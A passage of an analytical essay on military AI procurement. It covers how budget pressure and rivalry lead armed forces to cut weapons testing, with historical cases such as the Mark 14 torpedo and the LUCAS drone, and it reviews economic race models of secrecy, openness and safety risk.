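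State control of research could either slow the fielding of AI or hasten it. A ruling party that insists on controlling its army might distrust weapons that act on their own. But officials whose careers depend on meeting the party's targets may report that a system works when it doesn't, and they have less to fear from courts, auditors or journalists. I would not put much weight on either argument without evidence from tests.

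State-led programmes can field something too early even without Silicon Valley's involvement. In the United States, the V-22 and the B-29 both went ahead even though important tests had not been done. It would count against Sullivan's view if state-led programmes skipped tests as often as forces that buy commercial AI, but nobody has measured how often either does so.

### What matters more than the label

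The buyer's own tests matter most. A ministry can learn little from a supplier's research budget or patriotic intentions about whether a model can recognise a target in bad weather. The department's trials of each new Claude model are a better safeguard than Anthropic's terms of use were, provided the trials cover the use in question and someone can act on a bad result.

The next factor is the supplier's dependence on the sale. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, so it could afford to lose a contract capped at $200 million. The designation threatened it with far larger losses from other customers, and it still held out. The managers of a drone start-up with one product and one customer may know their product's faults as well as Anthropic knew its own, but have a strong reason to play them down. If Schwarz is right about venture capital, the danger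 is greatest among such firms, which attract much less attention than the makers of frontier models.

A company's refusal also has little effect when a competitor will take the work. In the United States one usually will, so companies' moral objections cannot be relied on to slow deployment. A refusal may even do harm if the company that withdraws knew most about the risk. Competition among suppliers is good for prices, but it does not ensure that the most candid supplier wins the contract.

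Finally, a contract can require a ministry to consider a supplier's warning without giving the supplier a veto. Suppose a ministry thinks six months of trials would reduce the chance of a serious failure by 0.1. With the earlier peacetime figures, the trials would avoid an expected loss of 10 but the delay would lose 12, so the ministry fields the system. If the maker then says it has never tested the model for this purpose, and the ministry raises its estimate to 0.2, the trials would avoid an expected loss of 20 and are worth running. The ministry still makes the decision, as Hegseth wants, but it must either run the trials or have a named official explain in writing why not. The "any lawful use" clause neither forbids nor requires such an arrangement, and a department in a hurry is unlikely to add it unprompted.

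## How the wish to save money affects testing and fielding

The wish to save money can lead armed forces to field AI early. When officials buy software to replace staff or expensive equipment, each month of testing postpones the savings. Testing also costs money, which gives officials another reason to shorten it. And when a system is cheap enough to lose, its owner may prefer to discover its faults in use instead of paying to look for them first.

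### Savings that begin with fielding

Suppose the system in the earlier peacetime example would also save 2 a month in wages. Its monthly benefit rises from 2 to 4, so delaying it six months for testing forgoes 24 instead of 12. The tests still avoid an expected loss of 20. The ministry now does better to field the system at once, even though the system is no safer.

But a tool that doesn't work saves no wages, and the people it replaces are the ones who could take over when it fails. If their departure increases the loss in a serious failure from 100 to 150, testing avoids an expected loss of 30 and is again worth the delay. An official who counts the saved wages but forgets that no one will be there to take over will field the system too early.

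*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned warfare, warns against relying too readily on unmanned weapons to justify having fewer troops. A force that does so may plan unrealistically in peacetime and be shocked by the cost of a war. Daniel Vardiman, a former US Navy fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, is more optimistic. He expects automation to make a force readier and more effective, but not necessarily to lower the military budget. If he is right, a ministry that adds the wages to B may be counting money it will spend elsewhere.

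The US Department of Defense has been cutting staff while expanding its use of AI. It requested about 48,400 fewer full-time civilian posts than in the 2025 fiscal year, a reduction of 5.9 per cent, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026). These figures cover the whole civilian workforce, so they don't measure what AI has saved. The law requires the department to analyse the effects of such cuts, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it had no plan to review them, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Without a review, it will be hard to tell whether software took over the work of those who left or the work just stopped.

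### Testing as an expense

In the RAND study *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004), Fox, Boito and colleagues found that testing accounted for an average of about 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. They counted whole-system tests by contractors and the government but left out component tests and the cost of building and maintaining test ranges, so the full share is higher.

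Programmes spend most of their testing money late in development, when overspending elsewhere has become obvious. RAND found that managers then often come under considerable pressure to speed up or reduce testing to recover some of the overrun. A programme that has overspent on its engines may therefore cut back on testing, whatever condition the aircraft is in.

The possible savings are smaller than the averages suggest. If testing takes 21 per cent of an aircraft's development costs, dropping a third of the tests saves 7 per cent of those costs. The saving is a smaller share of the aircraft's lifetime cost, which also includes production and operation.

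Some managers had proposed much smaller test programmes, arguing that simulation could replace expensive live trials. RAND found that simulation made live tests less risky and often shorter, but in many programmes parts of the simulation were not mature enough to replace them. Testing's share of development costs had stayed roughly constant for decades, probably because more complicated weapons offset the gains from better methods. Almost everyone RAND interviewed worried about testing systems that depend heavily on software. The study is too old to give a figure for today's AI, but there is little reason to expect testing to take a smaller share of costs for software that changes every few months.

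Managers can sometimes cut tests without losing much. RAND found that joint teams of contractors and officials avoided duplicate trials, and some people in the industry thought the government's test ranges were overcautious. But other studies had concluded that most programmes had already removed the majority of unnecessary tests. In 2004 the head of the US Navy nevertheless set a goal of reducing testing costs by 20 per cent. Working groups then looked for ways to achieve it, according to a study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy. Setting the target before identifying the savings puts pressure on testers to judge a fifth of their work unnecessary, even if it is needed.

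### The claimed saving of $300 million

In a 2025 memo cutting the staff of the Pentagon's testing office, Hegseth said the changes would save "more than $300 million per year". The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a loss of 96, according to Military Times, though the GAO's breakdown by branch shows a smaller loss. If the whole saving came from those 96 posts, each would have cost about $3 million a year, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably from the contractor support that the memo also ended.

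The memo does not explain the figure or identify who carried out the study behind the cut, as a former senior defence official pointed out to DefenseScoop soon after its release. More than a year later, members of the Senate and House armed services committees were still asking for an explanation in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter puts the cut to the office's budget at almost 80 per cent and says the department had not justified the reorganisation as of May 2026. The department had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was involved in the internal review.

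The letter's signatories want the cut reversed, so they are not neutral. The GAO's audit did not settle the matter either, because it examined staffing and oversight rather than the claimed savings. The office had regained 15 civilian posts by January 2026, so some of the saving has probably disappeared.

Even if the figure is right, the saving is about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States appropriated for defence in 2026. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed it. A few bad purchases would be enough to prove that forecast right. The US Army, for example, spent hundreds of millions of dollars pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow drone. A testing office that stopped one such project a year would save roughly as much as it costs.

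The cut was meant to speed up deployment as well as save money. According to the memo, the functions being removed had a bad effect on "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". Defence spending was at a record level, so a shortage of money is a weak explanation for the cut.

Outsiders will struggle to check whether the cut saves more than it costs. According to the letter, by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. The public used to be able to learn from those reports which weapons had serious faults.

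### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is an older example of a weapon whose faults went undiscovered until war because the Navy saved money on tests. The Naval Torpedo Station, a government factory in Newport, Rhode Island, developed it in the 1930s. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and during the Depression the Navy was reluctant to blow them up in tests. Crews practised with dummy warheads, then recovered the torpedoes and reused them.

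The Mark 14 torpedo had a secret magnetic exploder, designed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel. In 1926 engineers had tried the exploder twice against an old submarine, using an earlier torpedo, and it failed once and worked once. They did not repeat the test with a live warhead against a ship before the United States entered the Second World War. The Navy offered its ordnance bureau an old destroyer as a target, on condition that the bureau use no live warhead and pay to refloat the ship if a torpedo sank it. The bureau declined.

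Submarine crews in the Pacific reported that their torpedoes kept passing under Japanese ships or failing to explode. The ordnance bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. Correcting the depth exposed another fault, a magnetic exploder that often went off too early. Commanders began disabling it in mid-1943, which revealed that the ordinary contact exploder tended to jam when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. The Navy confirmed this by dropping torpedoes from a crane onto steel plates. It did not have a reliable torpedo until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor.

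The tests that found these faults were cheap, and the Navy could have run them in peacetime. The Mark 14 took years to develop, so a force can field a weapon too early even when it isn't in a hurry. The officials who saved money on torpedoes in the 1930s were mostly not the people who went to sea with them in 1942, so the harm fell mainly on others in the same navy.

Thrift was only part of the cause. Secrecy kept crews from learning about the exploder, and Newport both designed the torpedo and judged whether it worked. German torpedoes had similar faults early in the war. But cost directly reduced the number of live warheads the Navy was willing to fire, and live firing would have exposed the faults.

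### LUCAS, a drone cheap enough to lose

Newport would have had less reason to avoid live tests if torpedoes had been cheap. The American attack drone LUCAS costs about $35,000, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million, enough to buy 57 of the drones, though each drone carries a warhead of only about 20 to 40 pounds.

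The LUCAS drone first flew in combat against Iran in early 2026, less than a year after its maker, SpektreWorks, won the $30 million contract. Work on it began during the Biden administration, when a small defence department team took apart a Shahed recovered from Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Jacobs in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*. Officials chose LUCAS over more mature systems while it was still a mock-up, which former officers called controversial. Sandboxx's *The LUCAS drone is a needed addition to America's arsenal* reports about 12 months of development and testing before it entered service.

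There were good reasons to accept lighter testing. Iran and Russia had already shown in war that the basic design worked, and SpektreWorks also sells the drone as a practice target that imitates the Shahed, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*. A copy of a proven airframe has fewer unknowns than a new targeting model, and most of the uncertainty probably lies in the software and communications that the Americans added.

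Officials told the Journal that LUCAS strikes contributed to an 83 per cent fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. Other weapons were hitting Iran at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to LUCAS. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to answer detailed questions from Aerospace America. LUCAS is an example of a cheap weapon reaching combat quickly, but this evidence doesn't show that it was tested well enough.

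A Ukrainian soldier gave Steckler the usual argument for light testing: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The argument is sound when the only loss is the device, the user can see that it failed and a replacement is available. A surveillance drone that crashes in an empty field meets all three conditions.

Fielding a cheap device without full testing is unsound when its failure could do serious harm. The US Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s, and a soldier whose armour fails may be wounded or killed before he can stop using it. The owner of a $35,000 attack drone loses the same amount whether it lands in the sea or hits a clinic instead of a radar, so the price doesn't reflect the harm. Targeting software keeps running when it is wrong, so its users may not know that they should stop using it.

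A low price also makes tests cheaper, so a buyer can afford to lose drones in testing as well as in battle. LUCAS drones cost $35,000 each, so 100 test flights that each destroyed one would use up $3.5 million worth of drones. The Marine Corps placed an early order for about 6,000, which would cost $210 million at that price, so the test flights would add less than 2 per cent.

### The same fault in 100 uses and in 100,000

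Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone costs $30,000 and has a fault that makes it fail in 1 per cent of uses. In 19 out of 20 failures it crashes harmlessly, and in the other it strikes the wrong place.

| Expected result | 100 uses | 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1 | 1,000 |
| Value of the drones that fail | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Strikes on the wrong place | 0.05 | 50 |

A hundred test flights would have a 63 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once. Three hundred would raise the chance to 95 per cent but use up drones worth $9 million. That is far too much to spend to protect 100 later flights, but it is worth spending to protect 100,000, even without counting the misdirected strikes. Including the 50 strikes on the wrong place makes the case for testing much stronger. The fault and the price of the drone are the same in both columns, so a ministry can't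 decide how much to test from a low price alone.

The averages also don't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose the force launches 1,000 drones a day for 100 days. If each drone has an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten fail every day, and commanders can allow for that by sending a few extra. But if the fault appears only when the enemy uses a particular jamming signal, and the enemy uses it on just one day, all 1,000 failures happen on that day. The second fault causes about as many failures in total, but it can lose a battle because it disables every drone at once. Hundreds of test flights without the signal would not reveal it.

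Mass production makes shared faults more important. The department plans to build LUCAS drones in large numbers, according to *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The government owns the design and has picked five manufacturers, each expected to make about 300 a month. A design flaw would appear in every manufacturer's drones, and each factory could add faults of its own. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports a $9 million contract to show that robots can make the drone at remote sites, which would also need inspection.

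The argument that cheap things need little testing is weakest for software, because software can be used on a large scale so quickly. Building 100,000 drones at 1,500 a month would take more than five years, but a program that checks 5,000 images a day makes its 100,000th judgement on the twentieth day. Copying the program to another headquarters also costs almost nothing.

### What cheap weapons have done in past wars

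Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argued for cheap systems in a 2023 article in the Journal of Strategic Studies. They wrote that speed, range and precision can win battles but rarely give a state a lasting advantage. In their view, a technology transforms military power when it lets a state fight for longer by making war less expensive or less politically damaging, for example by reducing casualties or the loss of public support.

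One example is the rise of infantry in medieval Europe. In the mid-thirteenth century, a knight's equipment cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. By the early fifteenth century, an archer could equip himself well for £1 6s 8d, a twenty-fourth as much, so a ruler could field many more men for the same money. Expensive defences could also ruin a state. Siena began building new fortifications in 1553. When enemies invaded in 1554, the fortifications were only half finished, and Siena had spent so much on them that it couldn't raise an army to relieve the city. Florence eventually annexed the republic.

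Schneider and Macdonald think that the United States has concentrated on limiting the political damage of war. Since the Vietnam War, it has used unmanned systems to keep its own people out of danger while commanders stayed in control. These systems need sensors, satellite links and remote crews, which make them expensive and therefore scarce. For a war between great powers, Schneider and Macdonald recommend large numbers of cheap, expendable systems that support crewed forces and exhaust the enemy's defences.

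LUCAS fits this advice, but the article also warns that cheap autonomy leaves more decisions to the machine, and that less human control leads to accidents and unintended escalation. In its view, these may matter little in a war that is already bloody, but a great deal in a limited one, where a government is trying to coerce an enemy without starting a larger war. The article is not about testing, but it implies that a cheap weapon needs stricter trials before a crisis than before a total war, because one stray drone in a crisis could do more harm than the loss of a thousand in a long war.

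Schneider and Macdonald's history covers a few well-chosen cases, and in each of them other things changed besides price. The price of a longbow also leaves out the years of practice an archer needed to use it well. A cheap drone has similar hidden costs in training, communications and repair, though Schneider and Macdonald do say buyers must count them.

### When saving money delays AI

Tight budgets can also keep armed forces from buying new technology. In 2016, when the US Army was short of money, Major General Michael Lundy, who commanded its aviation centre, dismissed the idea of buying more drones, warning that "you start taking away from manned platforms", Steckler reports. Michael Horowitz, who helped lead the work on LUCAS, told the Journal that the United States had been spending "zero dollars" on that kind of weapon before LUCAS.

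Older programmes also have allies in Congress. The US Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that can better withstand jamming. The appropriations committees have repeatedly refused because they were dissatisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement. They may be right to be cautious, since retiring a working aircraft before its successor is ready would also be a mistake. Support for the Littoral Combat Ship is harder to justify, because members of both parties protected it for the sake of manufacturing jobs despite decades of technical trouble and rising costs.

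Congress also often funds the government through short-term resolutions, and defence technology companies complain that these make it hard to invest for the long term. The government shutdown of 2025 delayed money for some defence contracts. Such delays improve a product only if someone uses the time to test it.

Money may not be the main obstacle, however. Schneider's *Investing in Emerging Technologies* describes buying decisions as educated guesses that weigh known technologies against new ones. At a Hoover Institution event about her book with Macdonald, she said the main reason the US military buys some technologies over others is "service identity", meaning how each service sees itself and how it thinks wars should be fought. An air force that sees itself as a force of pilots may say it can't afford a drone when it would rather buy a crewed aircraft.

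The wish to save money can delay a project at first and rush it later. A new system struggles to get funding because older ones already have a place in the budget. If the project goes ahead and runs over budget, its managers are tempted to recover the money by cutting the final trials. If they do, the force receives the system late and poorly tested.

More money doesn't guarantee better testing. Sullivan points out that rich states can absorb failed bets on AI, and Steckler warns that larger budgets could push the Pentagon to buy immature technology. He thinks this may have contributed to Replicator's poor choice of drones. Record spending also did not protect the testing office, which suggests that tight budgets are not the main cause of skipped tests.

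Money for testing is safer when managers can't divert it. After the 2025 cut, Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the testing office to carry out its legal duties. The members who wrote to Hegseth say the department is not meeting this requirement. Even if it did, the law would protect only the office that oversees the tests. A programme manager who has overspent could still cut the trials, unless someone had set aside money for them at the start.

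## What models of technology races say about secrecy between rivals

Fear of a rival can shorten a test programme just as an overspent budget can, but governments rarely know how far the rival has got. Economists and political scientists have studied the effects of this uncertainty with race models, mathematical models in which competitors trade safety for speed to be first. In these models, knowing more about a rival makes some races safer, as one might expect, but makes others far more dangerous.

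### Two teams and one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they intend the model to cover any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

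Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It would then win with a system that works with probability just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the trailing team. It therefore stays behind only if

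(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose e = 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. It chooses a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent. A more careful leader would lose the race, because the trailing team would gain by overtaking it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 with a lead of 0.2, the trailing team would get 0.16 by staying behind and almost 0.6 by overtaking.

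### Why more knowledge can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, everyone knows everything. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with e = 0.8, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

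| Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how strong they are, because each has an even chance of winning anyway and is reluctant to spoil it by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. An army choosing between working products knows more than those researchers did, so the last two columns are more relevant to it.

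A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take risks that strong teams avoid. When both capabilities are public, the teams' safety choices depend only on the gap between them. Two examples with μ = 2 show how much difference this makes.

- The teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If they know how close they are, the leader's safety falls to 0.125 and the risk is 87.5 per cent.
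- The teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.2. If each knows only its own, the leader takes a 44 per cent risk, because it can't tell how weak its rival is. If it knows, it can afford full precautions.

Openness leads close rivals to take more risks and lets a leader with a weak rival take fewer. In the table, it does more good than harm until μ reaches about 1.5. Above that, the harm is greater, because two strong teams can still be close, while a weak team seldom wins, since its rival would have to be weak too. Armstrong and colleagues call the harm from knowing too much an information hazard.

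### When a small lead does not decide the race

This result assumes that the higher score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, two states again trade safety for performance, and in the basic version only the winner can cause a disaster, which harms both states equally. The state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much its lead matters. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), so a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of races when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 10.

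For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the equations give a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.8, they take full precautions when m is 2.5, run a 50 per cent risk when m is 5 and a 75 per cent risk when m is 10. As m grows without limit, their precautions fall towards zero, the level in the older model. Reducing precautions is worth the danger only if it is likely to win the race.

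Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information conditions. Complete ignorance is again at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on m. In the case they plot, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, openness is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As m falls, rivals who know they are equally capable soon become more careful. Weak states that don't know their rival's strength change their behaviour much less, so they remain dangerous under secrecy.

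Nobody has measured m for military AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end or when a new product only improves on an old one. For most military software, m is probably low at every stage. If Ding and Steckler are right that training and organisation decide who benefits from AI, a model that is slightly better or arrives a month earlier will seldom decide the outcome, and openness about capabilities should usually help. But officials act on what they believe m to be. Hegseth's "speed wins" implies that m is high, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

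Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. They use Sputnik, launched in 1957, as an example of information that intensified a race instead. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the launch showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. An American test failed that December, and a satellite reached orbit in January.

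These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but they don't test the model. In the model, states may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it was drawn from, and no one can bluff. The missile race began with a bluff and a bad estimate, so it fits Scharre's warning about perceived races better than it fits the model. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how many tests it skipped.

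### A trailing state that can still win

In both models, a close race between informed rivals is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that such a race is not always the most dangerous. In each of its model's many rounds, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is riskier. A state that knows more is stronger, and it can also get the same performance with less danger.

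A trailing state with a poor chance of winning doesn't take risks, so the race is safer when the gap is wide. But if enmity is high and the trailing state might still win with its cruder technology, it uses that technology before it understands the risks. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cutting across the track. If the state catches up, the danger falls because it can reach the same performance more safely.

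This model doesn't directly compare secrecy with openness, because both sides always know where they stand in the race. It does suggest that the effect of a leak or theft depends on who benefits. Stolen designs make the race more dangerous if they give a chance of winning to a competitor that had none, but they may make it safer if they go to one that is already capable and desperate.

Making the technology safer can also increase the total danger. In one of the paper's examples, with low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, neither does. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a version they had avoided. This doesn't happen if they were already using that version,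 which is more likely when enmity is high.

### Races that continue after someone is ahead

Armed forces compete over AI repeatedly. One side fields a system, the enemy adapts, and both update. A single update is worth much less than victory in a race for supremacy, so e is lower in these models. With e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for full precautions, whereas with e = 0.8 the same lead leaves a 75 per cent risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about the race to build a new fighter or tank, which is only slightly worse to lose than to win. The exception would be a system that let its owner disarm an opponent.

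In a continuing race, a state can also use information about its rival to decide whether to hold back. It can slow down, see whether its rival does the same and speed up again if it doesn't, whereas in a race run once, learning that a rival is close can only prompt it to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a continuing race between two companies and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each side chooses how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady, slower pace. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced side gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

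Suppose advancing together at full speed raises each side's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. By the model's formula, both sides do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year. Each side is still tempted to pull ahead alone. Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low enough, and only restraint is stable when it is high enough. At risks in between, either can last, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

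Fudenberg and Koh then let each side hide its progress until it deploys a system. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a side can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. This result is the opposite of the information hazard, and it is more relevant to armed forces that face the same rival year after year.

Better information about a rival can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain, because neither can count on the other to notice in time that it has stopped. If the delay is short, both eventually stop. But when each is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each loses less by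 waiting for the other to stop first. When detection is faster still, they stop early again. The model fits a ban on a line of research better than the fielding of weapons, because its danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and because a defence ministry can restart a programme it has paused.

### Who suffers, and whether safety slows anyone down

Most of these models assume a disaster that harms both sides. A military AI system that fails often harms its owner most, by shooting down a friendly aircraft or sending a unit to the wrong place. The first model can allow for this. Let d be what a state gets when its rival's system fails, which was 0 when the disaster struck everyone. The trailing state now stays behind if

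(1 − e)s + d(1 − s) ≥ s − Δ

so the leader can be as safe as (Δ + d)/(e + d). With e = 0.8, Δ = 0.2 and d = 0.5, its safety rises from 0.25 to 0.54, and the risk falls from 75 to 46 per cent. The trailing state is more willing to let a reckless leader win, since the leader will suffer most if the system fails.

The risk remains high because winning is still worth taking risks for. Stafford and colleagues find the same in a version of their model where a failure harms only the state that caused it. A state no longer has to act early to prevent a rival's disaster, but it still wants the reward for being first. Their example is the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

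None of these models includes anyone outside the race. In the models, a disaster harms the competitors, so they have some reason to avoid one. They lack that reason when a faulty targeting tool kills civilians whose deaths neither government counts as its own loss. The models therefore understate the temptation to field a system that mostly harms outsiders, even if they overstate it for one that endangers its own crew.

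The score c − s also falls with every precaution a team takes. A reader objected in a LessWrong discussion of the model that teams would need to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. For much military AI, the reader is right. A trial that stops a model from mistaking tractors for tanks makes it both safer and more useful. Suppose better performance makes up for half the speed lost to precautions, so the score becomes c − 0.5s. The trailing team must now cut its safety by twice the gap to overtake, so the leader can be twice as safe. With e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, the risk falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If better performance made up for all the lost speed, a team would gain no advantage by cutting precautions.

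A ministry that judges progress by delivery dates sees a trial's weeks of delay immediately, but sees the better performance later, possibly only in battle. The officials who decide therefore face the trade-off described in the models, even if the force as a whole does not.

How much risk competitors take also depends on their number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another two-player model, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when μ = 2 and e = 0.8, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take no risk, but five such teams take a 50 per cent risk. Each of the five has less chance of winning, so it has less to lose by neglecting safety.

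### Hiding a capability and hiding how it was tested

Secrecy between rivals can cover capability, meaning what a system can do, how many the force has and when it will arrive. It can also cover safety practice, meaning how the force tests its systems, what failure rate it accepts and who can stop a system from entering service.

The information hazard concerns only capability. When information is public in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals learn each other's capability, c. They never observe each other's level of safety, s, and have to infer it from each other's incentives. The models therefore contain no result that would justify a government's secrecy about how it tests its weapons.

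Openness about safety practice can help an agreement between rivals hold. In the earlier example of two teams with e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the 75 per cent risk leaves the leader with an expected 0.25 and the trailing team with 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would get 1 and the trailing team 0.2, so both would gain from an agreement. But once the leader had committed itself, the trailing team could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8. The agreement would hold only if the leader could detect the cut in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy for some races, but they note that it can interfere with building trust and so with reaching agreements.

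Some writers think agreement is easier than this example suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke, Futerman and Young see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather show restraint as long as the other does. A state in that position needs reassurance more than it needs the threat of punishment, and evidence of its rival's safety practice provides that reassurance. The argument probably does not apply to ordinary military AI, because a bad targeting tool does not threaten the survival of the state that uses it.

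*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people respond when they can see what a competitor is doing. The experiment paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

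The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. They then looked for other patterns, and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the patterns. The experiment also had no group of players who couldn't see their opponents' choices, so it can't show whether hiding those choices would have helped. If the main pattern holds, letting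 rivals see each other's choices could spread carelessness as well as care.

The two kinds of secrecy are hard to fully separate. A report that a drone loses its target in fog is evidence of honest testing, but an enemy could also use it to choose when to attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists other dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work might improve the rival's systems or expose sensitive knowledge, such as details of the digital infrastructure that the researchers want to protect. A state given better safety methods may also field a weapon it would otherwise have left alone, as Stafford and colleagues' finding about partial safety improvements implies. One answer is to attach a condition to sharing. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader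 shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

A government may be unable to fully reveal its AI capability even if it wants to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could examine the same AI model and disagree about who is ahead. Race models with fully informed rivals therefore describe an extreme case, and they don't establish how much real governments know about each other.

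Safety practices are easier to disclose. A state can publish how long its trials last, who runs them and who must approve the result without revealing much about whether the weapon works. The US Department of Defense already does some of this in Directive 3000.09. But a published rule reassures a rival only if the rival believes the department will follow it, and the Barrier Removal Board's power to grant waivers gives a rival reason to doubt that.

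## How armed forces respond to what rivals do and hide

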